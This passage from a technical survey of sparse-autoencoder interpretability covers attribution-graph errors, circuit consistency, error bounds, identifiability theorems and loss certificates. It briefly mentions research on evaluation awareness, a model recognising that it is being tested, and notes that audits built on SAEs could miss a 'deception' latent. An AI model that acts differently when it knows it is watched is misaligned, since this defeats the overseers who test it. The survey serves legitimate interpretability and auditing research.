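Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in the original model and in their frozen version of it, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. They suspect the missing normalisation steps explain much of the mismatch in size, so the frozen error is probably not the only cause.

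In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026) set one latent to zero in a TopK SAE and checked which latents fired in the SAE at the next layer. The set of latents that fired changed in 74–89% of cases across five public pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models. In those cases, latents that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in latent values.

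An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the same latents stay active. For one Pythia-70M pair, its median error in predicting the new latent values was 74% of the size of the true change. Li proposes adding the predicted change to the encoder sum of every latent, active or not, and then applying TopK again. This lowered the error to 12%. For SAEs with ReLU, the ordinary graph's error was 7.5%, because a ReLU latent rises smoothly from zero instead of jumping to the cutoff.

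Li also proves when a latent's on-or-off state is safe from errors in such a prediction. The margin is how far a latent's encoder sum must move before it switches on or off. Suppose an intervention changes the earlier activation by a vector $v$, and the derivatives of the layer between the SAEs change by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the way. If $u_j$ is latent $j$'s vector of encoder weights, the error in its predicted sum is at most

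$$\varepsilon_j = \tfrac12\,\lVert u_j \rVert\,L\,\lVert v \rVert^2.$$

A latent keeps its predicted state if its predicted margin is larger than $\varepsilon_j$ plus the largest such error among latents on the other side of the cutoff. For example, if $\lVert u_j \rVert = 1$ for every latent, $L = 0.1$ and $\lVert v \rVert = 2$, each error is at most 0.2, so a margin above 0.4 is enough. Halving $\lVert v \rVert$ lowers the required margin to 0.1.

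In practice nobody knows $L$ exactly. Li estimated it at three points along each intervention, and the estimate isn't guaranteed to hold between those points. Li's check accepted 59–87% of the predicted states, and none of those was wrong. The bound covers which latents are active in the SAE, but not whether those latents match the network's features.

The graph that applies TopK again predicted the latents better than the ordinary graph but predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li put each graph's predicted latent values back into Pythia-70M, kept the old residual, and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph, 0.285 for the graph that applies TopK again, and 0.237 for a baseline that predicted no change.

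The frozen residual explains this. Take an SAE that keeps one latent, with possible directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The activation $(5.1, 5.0)$ has the reconstruction $(5.1, 0)$ and the residual $(0, 5.0)$. Now an intervention lowers the first number by 0.2. The activation becomes $(4.9, 5.0)$, the second latent takes over, and the true residual becomes $(4.9, 0)$. Someone who correctly predicts the new latent but keeps the old residual gets

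$$(0,\,5.0) + (0,\,5.0) = (0,\,10.0).$$

Someone who wrongly assumes that the first latent stays active gets $(4.9, 0) + (0, 5.0) = (4.9, 5.0)$, which is exactly right. The network changed only slightly, while the latents and the residual both changed a lot, and their changes almost cancelled.

The SAEs in this test left 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained, so even a fairly small residual can change a lot when someone intervenes. Li tested small models and one behaviour, and larger SAEs may do better. Anyone who wants to know what an intervention does can avoid the problem by rerunning the model. Rerunning was also 3.5 times faster than Li's graph for the 48 interventions he timed together on a data-centre GPU.

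### Whether a circuit describes the task

A circuit found on a few prompts may not describe how the model handles the task in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. They mainly used units that need no SAE (whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or single MLP neurons), so their results show which problems remain without reconstruction error.

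They took the top 10% of units for each example and measured what share recurred in at least half of the examples of the same task. The median was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but 3.9% for neurons. The head and MLP circuits weren't specific to their tasks, though, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, though less consistent across examples.

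The choice of method also had a large effect. Two standard ways of estimating importance gave circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. One of these methods gave circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. A circuit can therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits built from latents don't solve either problem. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar when no single latent was active on all twelve prompts they had collected that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". The team usually groups related latents by hand, which makes a graph easier to read but adds a judgment that another researcher might make differently.

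Changing the SAE's seed also changes the graph. In Karl Li's experiments, rewriting one SAE's latents as combinations of another's recovered 85% of the first SAE's graph, measured by squared size. This fell to 47% when the second graph included only its own active latents. Most of the loss came from latents just below the firing threshold, so small differences in which latents fire can make two graphs look quite different.

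### Latents as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers defend SAEs as a way to find hypotheses, which they then check by other means. A latent doesn't have to be accurate for this, as long as it leads someone to run the right test. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs this way, changing the latents that a graph marks as important and checking whether the model responds as expected. Across pairs of latents, the graph's estimate of how strongly one affects the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first.

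Marks and colleagues give an example of a hypothesis that held up. As in the spurious correlation removal (SCR) test, they trained a classifier on data in which gender always matched profession (professor or nurse). A person then inspected the latents that influenced the classifier and removed those unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Chanin criticized the use of SCR scores to judge SAEs. Marks and colleagues were instead trying to improve accuracy on balanced data, so their result stands even if some of the latents were mislabeled.

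Latents also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. They noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before training any of the probes reported above, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise used a latent to discover many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but they later found that logistic regression could have revealed the same errors.

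Attribution graphs can be useful in the same limited way. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* reports that a classifier trained on the structure of these graphs could predict which steps in a model's written reasoning were wrong. Researchers can measure the classifier's accuracy on steps already marked right or wrong, even if some of the graph's nodes are mislabelled. The error patterns differed between kinds of reasoning task, so anyone using the classifier on a new kind of task would need to test it again first. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that, despite the failures they document, recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

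Simpler methods can outperform more complex ones in safety work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, where simply adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now judges interpretability methods by their performance on measurable safety-related tasks. The team had already made basic SAE research a lower priority after its results on harmful intent, though it still recommends SAEs for investigating unexplained behaviour.

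Testing hypotheses drawn from latents will usually expose a problem that isn't there, but it won't find a real problem that the SAE misses, because no latent points to it and nobody runs the test. Testing therefore works well for claims that a model has some problem and poorly for claims that it has none. Claims that a model has no problem need a search that doesn't start from latents, such as probes trained on labelled examples, but probes cover only the problems that someone thought to label.

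## Mathematical guarantees and error bounds

A mathematical bound on an SAE's error could cover even problems that nobody has labelled, provided its assumptions hold for real networks. Shrinkage, one such error, has an exact formula.

### Shrinkage

Suppose a latent has the right direction and its correct value is $a$. An SAE trained with a size penalty chooses the value $z \ge 0$ that minimises

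$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

The derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the minimum is at $z = 0$. With $\lambda = 1$, correct values of 0.1 and 0.4 both come out as 0.

If two latents fire together and the cosine between their directions is $c$, the same calculation makes each of them too low by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1 + c)}.$$

An uncertainty budget needs errors like this one, whose cause, sign and size are known. Someone could add the missing amount back to every latent that fired, but not to those that shrank to zero. The calculation assumes that the directions are right and that the encoder finds the minimum, which a one-step encoder may not do.

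Gated SAEs, designed by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and others, avoid the error in a different way. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that Gated SAEs separate detecting which features are present from estimating their size. Each latent has two encoder sums, a gate $g$ that decides whether it fires and a magnitude $m$ that sets its value. The penalty applies only to $g$. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ may lower the gate from 5 to 4.5, but the latent still fires at 5. The penalty still influences which latents fire, so a Gated SAE can learn one "French legal text" latent instead of separate latents for "French" and "legal".

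### When only one code fits

Correcting the size of a latent does not help if the wrong latent fired. Mathematicians call the list of latent values $z$ a code. They began studying the conditions under which an activation has only one sparse code long before SAEs existed.

When the dictionary $D$ is known and reconstruction is perfect, whether an activation has a unique sparse code depends on the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. A set is linearly dependent if one direction in it is a weighted sum of the others. If $\text{spark}(D) > 2k$, no activation has two different codes with $k$ active latents each. Suppose two such codes, $z$ and $z'$, give the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Any $2k$ directions in $D$ are linearly independent, so $z - z'$ must be zero and the codes are the same.

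Three directions in a plane break the condition. Let "French" be $(1, 0)$, "legal" $(0, 1)$ and "French legal text" $(0.6, 0.8)$. The spark is 3, but two active latents require more than 4. The activation $(9, 8)$ then has two codes:

$$9\,(1,0) + 8\,(0,1) = 3\,(1,0) + 10\,(0.6,\,0.8).$$

Both are exact and both use two latents, but "legal" has the value 8 in one and is silent in the other.

Random directions almost never fail this way. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, any 2,304 random directions are linearly independent, so the spark is 2,305, far more than the 120 that 60 active latents require. Trained directions aren't random, though, and computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard, so in practice nobody can check whether they meet this requirement.

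A simpler test uses $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Any $2k$ directions are linearly independent if $(2k - 1)\mu < 1$. For $k = 40$ this requires $\mu < 0.013$, but even random directions in Gemma have a typical cosine of 0.02. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, $(k - 1)\mu < 1$. This condition doesn't guarantee a unique code, because the French example satisfies it ($0.8 < 1$) and has two codes.

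Wang and colleagues also describe a 2025 result by Song and others about a round-trip condition, $E(Dz) = z$, which requires the encoder to recover every code with $k$ active latents from that code's reconstruction. If the condition holds, no two such codes can share a reconstruction, so the spark must exceed $2k$. By their account, a TopK SAE meets this condition if it has exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. Zero error on the training data isn't enough, because an encoder that always maps $(9, 8)$ to the first of the two codes for $(9, 8)$ would reconstruct it without error but never recover the second.

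Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that training finds the unique answer. Wang and colleagues prove that their Ordered SAE, which trains latents to come in order of frequency, recovers the true dictionary at any global minimum of its loss if the true dictionary's spark is large enough. The proof relies on an older uniqueness result that also requires varied data, because countless dictionaries can reconstruct a single activation. They then generated activations by combining 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, five at a time. Such directions almost certainly meet the spark condition. The average cosine between a learned direction and its true counterpart was 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.81 for the Ordered SAE. A global minimum would have given an average cosine of 1, so neither SAE reached it.

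### A bound on codes when reconstruction is imperfect

Real SAEs leave a residual, so an activation can have many acceptable codes. To limit how far apart these can be, one needs a stronger condition on the dictionary than spark. The restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès and others used for recovering signals from few measurements, requires that

$$(1 - \delta)\,\lVert v \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dv \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

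for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If $\delta = 0$, any $2k$ directions are perpendicular. If $\delta$ is below 1, the spark exceeds $2k$.

Now suppose that two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with $k$ active latents, both rebuild $x$ to within a distance $\varepsilon$. Their reconstructions are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so

$$\sqrt{1 - \delta}\;\lVert z - z' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert Dz - Dz' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert Dz - x \rVert + \lVert x - Dz' \rVert \;\le\; 2\varepsilon,$$

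$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}}.$$

If the dictionary's directions were exactly the network's features, $z'$ could be the true code, and the inequality would bound the error in the SAE's reading, which is what an auditor wants.

At an FVU of 20%, $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ of the activation's length, measured from the average activation. Even with $\delta = 0$, the two codes may differ by 0.89 of that length. This difference is as large as the code itself if the code's values are the best ones for its active latents, because the code then accounts for 80% of the squared length, and $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. The table gives the same calculation for other values, with $\delta = 0$ throughout.

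| FVU | Permitted difference, as a share of the code's length |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 10% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 42% | 170% |

Delisle and Tan's 44 released SAEs had FVUs between 5% and 42%. If 60 latents fire equally strongly, each activation is 13% of the code's L2 norm, so the bound can show that a given latent should have fired only if the FVU is below about 0.4%. The FVU is also an average, so the error on a particular token can be much larger.

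The bound describes the worst case, but large disagreements between codes are easy to construct. Suppose an activation contains 25 perpendicular features of equal strength, the dictionary has all of them, and TopK keeps 20. Any 20 of them give an FVU of 20%, so two codes with the same error can each include five latents that the other lacks, and a "deception" latent may be among them.

Trained dictionaries are also unlikely to have a small $\delta$. In the simplest case, when a "short" latent absorbs "starts with S", its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with that of the "starts with S" latent. This pair alone makes $\delta$ at least 0.71 and the bound 1.85 times as large. Three directions in a plane make $\delta$ at least 1, and then there is no bound.

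### When the dictionary is unknown

The inequality compares two codes on one known dictionary. In practice, nobody knows the network's features, and each training run learns its own dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a version of the inequality for two SAEs that learned different dictionaries from the same data. They aim for agreement between runs, which they call a "bare minimum" requirement, rather than agreement with the network.

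They first prove that even a perfectly repeatable dictionary may not be enough. Their counterexample adds directions within a plane that two latents already span, as in the French example, so an encoder can switch between codes without changing the reconstruction.

For their positive result, they require the isometry condition only for latents active on any two observed inputs, not for every possible combination of latents. If both SAEs meet it and rebuild every activation to within $\varepsilon$, the codes satisfy

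$$\lVert z - \Pi z' \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}} + \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,C\,\eta\,(B + \varepsilon)}{1 - \delta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1 - \delta}}.$$

Here $\Pi$ matches the latents of the two SAEs, $B$ is the largest norm of an activation, and $C$ depends on $\delta$ and is at least 3. The number $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are among inputs that activate the same latents. The first term is the bound for a known dictionary, and the second is added because the dictionary has to be learned.

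This guarantee requires a very small $\varepsilon$. For activations of length 1, 40 active latents, and the most favourable values, $\delta = 0$ and $\zeta = 1$, the first term is $2\varepsilon$ and the second is about $480\varepsilon$. Guaranteeing that the codes differ by less than a tenth of the activation's length would require $\varepsilon \approx 0.0002$.

The theorem also assumes that $\varepsilon$ is below a certain limit, which is 0.0066 in this favourable case. At that limit the bound is 3.2, which is uninformative because two codes of length 1 can differ by at most 2. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues report squared errors of 0.148 to 0.179 for activations of length 1, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.38. Their best SAE on synthetic data had a squared error of 0.001, or an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.03, which is also above the limit. For 40 active latents, the proof constructs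 a $\zeta$ of at most about $10^{-31}$, far below the favourable value of 1, and the limit on $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion.

The theorem therefore describes a limit in which the two SAEs must converge to the same latents as the error goes to zero and everything else stays fixed. It doesn't bound the disagreement between any SAEs that the paper reports.

After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. While doing so, they found that their original assumption about varied data was too weak. It guaranteed varied codes among inputs that activate the same latents in one SAE, but the proof needs those inputs to share their active latents in the other SAE too. They replaced the assumption and repaired the proof. The Lean version covers non-probabilistic equivalents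 of the theorems.

Their experiments tested whether better-conditioned dictionaries give more repeatable codes. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values largest in absolute value, so latents can be negative. iSAE adds a penalty that pushes dictionaries towards the isometry condition, and iSAE-ME also uses a five-step encoder. The last column gives the number of active latents that two runs share, divided by the number active in either run.

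| SAE on Pythia-160M | Squared error | Isometry score (lower is better) | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.38 |

On one kind of synthetic data, iSAE-ME had an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia, it had a lower error and a better isometry score than TopK, and its latent values differed less between runs, but its overlap was slightly lower. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

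A good isometry score doesn't show that the condition holds, either. The score averages over about 80 directions at a time, while the theorem depends on the worst combination. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, violate the condition completely but add only about 0.02 to the score.

### Recovering the network's features

Cui and colleagues study whether an SAE agrees with the network itself. They assume that an activation is a sum of features, each present independently with the same probability, and that the SAE has no size penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. They prove that a dictionary with exactly the right directions minimises the reconstruction error if features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

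Even this dictionary can give wrong readings. Suppose two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The activation contains only the difference, so the SAE gives 0.2 for the stronger feature and 0 for the other. With three features 120 degrees apart and strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it gives 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call these effects shrinking and vanishing. They come from interference between features, not from a size penalty, so a Gated SAE would not fix them.

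The errors in the two examples have different sources. With the opposite pair, the network has already lost the information, so no instrument could recover it. In the three-feature example, the simple encoder failed to find the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which would have rebuilt the activation exactly and kept the order of the two strongest features.

Full recovery is possible in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, because two features then almost never occur together and so don't interfere. Cui and colleagues prove that the correct dictionary is optimal in this limit, and that it is the only optimum if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Language models are far from this limit, since their SAEs typically use dozens of latents on each token.

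The recovery theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $2n$ such directions, which is 4,608 for Gemma 2 2B. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries for that model have about 16,000 latents. If the network has more than twice as many features as dimensions, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### What an optimal dictionary must look like

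*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under the usual objective with a size penalty. It assumes an ideal encoder but makes no assumption about how the activations arose.

One condition concerns pairs of latents. For latents $i$ and $j$, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $\bar z_j$ the average value of $j$. For an optimal dictionary, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

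$$\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j} - 1$$

on tokens where latent $i$ is silent. If the latents fire independently and rarely, this range runs from $-1$ to far above 1, so any angle is allowed. But let $i$ be "dog" and $j$ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is silent, "labrador" is silent too, and the expression equals $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents would have to be identical.

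A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", both firing on labradors, is therefore never optimal, whatever the angle between them or their frequencies. Absorption and splitting both avoid this overlap by making the latents mutually exclusive. This strengthens Chanin and colleagues' argument that absorption lowers the loss. If a network represents such a hierarchy, an SAE that fully minimizes this objective must misrepresent it.

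Nelson and colleagues exclude the same case by assumption. Their theorem requires that, for any two latents, some input that activates the first shares no active latents with some input that activates the second. This is impossible if "labrador" fires only when "dog" does. The theorem therefore can't apply to the correct dictionary, though it can guarantee that two runs learn the same absorbing one.

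Dorrell also works out what an optimal SAE can leave in the residual. If "labrador" has no latent of its own, part of it has to go into the "dog" latent, even if their directions are perpendicular, which resembles hedging. A feature that varies independently of the latents is easier to omit. If it is rare and has strength $a$, it can stay in the residual as long as its cosine with every latent is below about $\lambda/2a$. Above that, its component along a latent would exceed $\lambda/2$, the threshold in the shrinkage formula. If it is perpendicular to every latent, it can be missing from an optimal dictionary of limited size, however strong it is.

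With unlimited latents, the residual at the optimum is at most $\lambda/2$ for every activation. But that dictionary is useless for interpretation, because the penalty favours a separate latent for every direction in which an activation lies, much like the infinitely wide SAE in Gao and colleagues' footnote. One latent pointing straight at an activation incurs a smaller penalty than several that add up to it.

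The theory explains some real observations. Dorrell shows that a signal along a single line needs at most two latents, in opposite directions, and that one is enough if the signal is at its minimum more than half the time. The two-latent case matches the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found among dense latents. Dorrell also tested a GPT-2 SAE on the kind of text it was trained on and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. He found none on English Wikipedia either, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for words like "as" was active.

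These tests could warn a researcher, with little computation, that an SAE no longer suits the text. Passing them is weak evidence that the latents are right, because a dictionary with feature absorption passes them while the correct hierarchy fails. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and that he derived them for the basic objective, not for particular designs such as TopK.

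### A certificate for the model's loss

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss. The bound can be computed for an existing SAE, using the SAE's reconstruction.

They first run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens and collect every latent that is among the 64 most active on any token. These latents form the pool. On $N$ new passages of 32 tokens each, they measure the model's loss when it runs on reconstructions that use only the pool. With 95% confidence, the original model's true average loss $R$ then satisfies

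$$R \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{pool}} + \hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\hat\eta + \Delta\left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 60}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 120}{2N}}\right).$$

$\hat R_{\text{pool}}$ is the measured loss with the pool. $\hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average size of the change in loss when the full SAE replaces the activation. $\hat\eta$ is the share of passages that need a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible change in loss on such a passage. The last term accounts for the limited sample of $N$ passages.

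The loss normally has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which makes $\Delta$ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. (One bit is 0.69 nats.)

With 10,000 passages and an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the four terms are 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, for a total of about 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is below the 16.97 bits that a uniform guess would give. They also compute a stricter version that holds for every pool of the same size at once, though they acknowledge that ordinary testing doesn't need it. The table shows results at the number of passages where the stricter version first became informative.

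| Model | Passages | Measured loss | Direct bound | Bound through the SAE | Stricter version | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma 2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

Running the original model on the same passages without an SAE gives a direct bound on the model's loss. This bound is always tighter than the one obtained through the SAE, so the SAE isn't needed for this purpose. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, but they want to know whether the reconstruction keeps enough of the model's predictive behaviour for the bound obtained through the SAE to be informative.

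That is a low bar. The pool's loss already includes the damage done by the SAE, and $\hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ adds it again, so the certificate is roughly the model's own loss plus twice the splice cost. For Llama it stays informative until the splice cost reaches about $(16.97 - 5.29)/2 \approx 5.8$ bits, at which point the typical probability of the right token has fallen by a factor of more than 50. The results by layer show how bad an SAE can be and still pass:

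| Llama-3-8B | Loss with SAE | Same top prediction | Bound with unlimited passages | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 5.29 | | | 63.4% |
| Layer 4 | 15.72 | 1% | 26.3 | 27.3% |
| Layer 16 | 10.72 | 18% | 17.0 | 40.3% |
| Layer 20 | 8.73 | 36% | 12.5 | 44.1% |
| Layer 30 | 6.21 | 67% | 7.2 | 58.2% |

The SAE at layer 20 passes, even though using its reconstructions changes the model's top prediction on nearly two thirds of tokens. The SAE at layer 16 narrowly fails. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that reconstructions were better at later layers and that the remaining layers amplified their errors less. The choice of layer made little difference in GPT-2. The results for Llama's early layers may also be unusually poor because the experiments used 64 active latents, while the SAEs had been trained with 192.

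### Whether the certificate covers an interpretation

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and exclude the meaning of latents. The formula doesn't capture meaning because its two main terms depend only on $\hat x$ and it doesn't use labels. Like the FVU and the splice cost, those terms can't distinguish separate latents from a merged one. Li's margin bound for attribution graphs has a similar limit.

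In one experiment, randomly reassigning the values among latents greatly increased the loss in all three models. This shows that the reconstruction depends on the learned directions, but as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out, the loss would also increase with an uninterpretable dictionary.

Like the rule of three, the guarantee applies only to text drawn the same way as the test passages, which came from a public collection of web pages. The certificate stayed informative when recomputed on text with 15% of the tokens replaced by random ones, but not on entirely random text.

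The most useful result for an auditor comes from an experiment on smaller pools of latents. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal dropped the roughly 17,400 latents that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the 2.24 million tokens. On 89% of the test passages, at least one of the dropped latents would have fired, but the measured loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits.

The certificate rose from 7.92 to 22.89 bits because its calculation uses the maximum possible damage for every passage that needs a missing latent. It therefore overstated the loss by about 15 bits. But removing 17,400 latents barely changed the loss, and a latent for deceptive text could easily have been among them.
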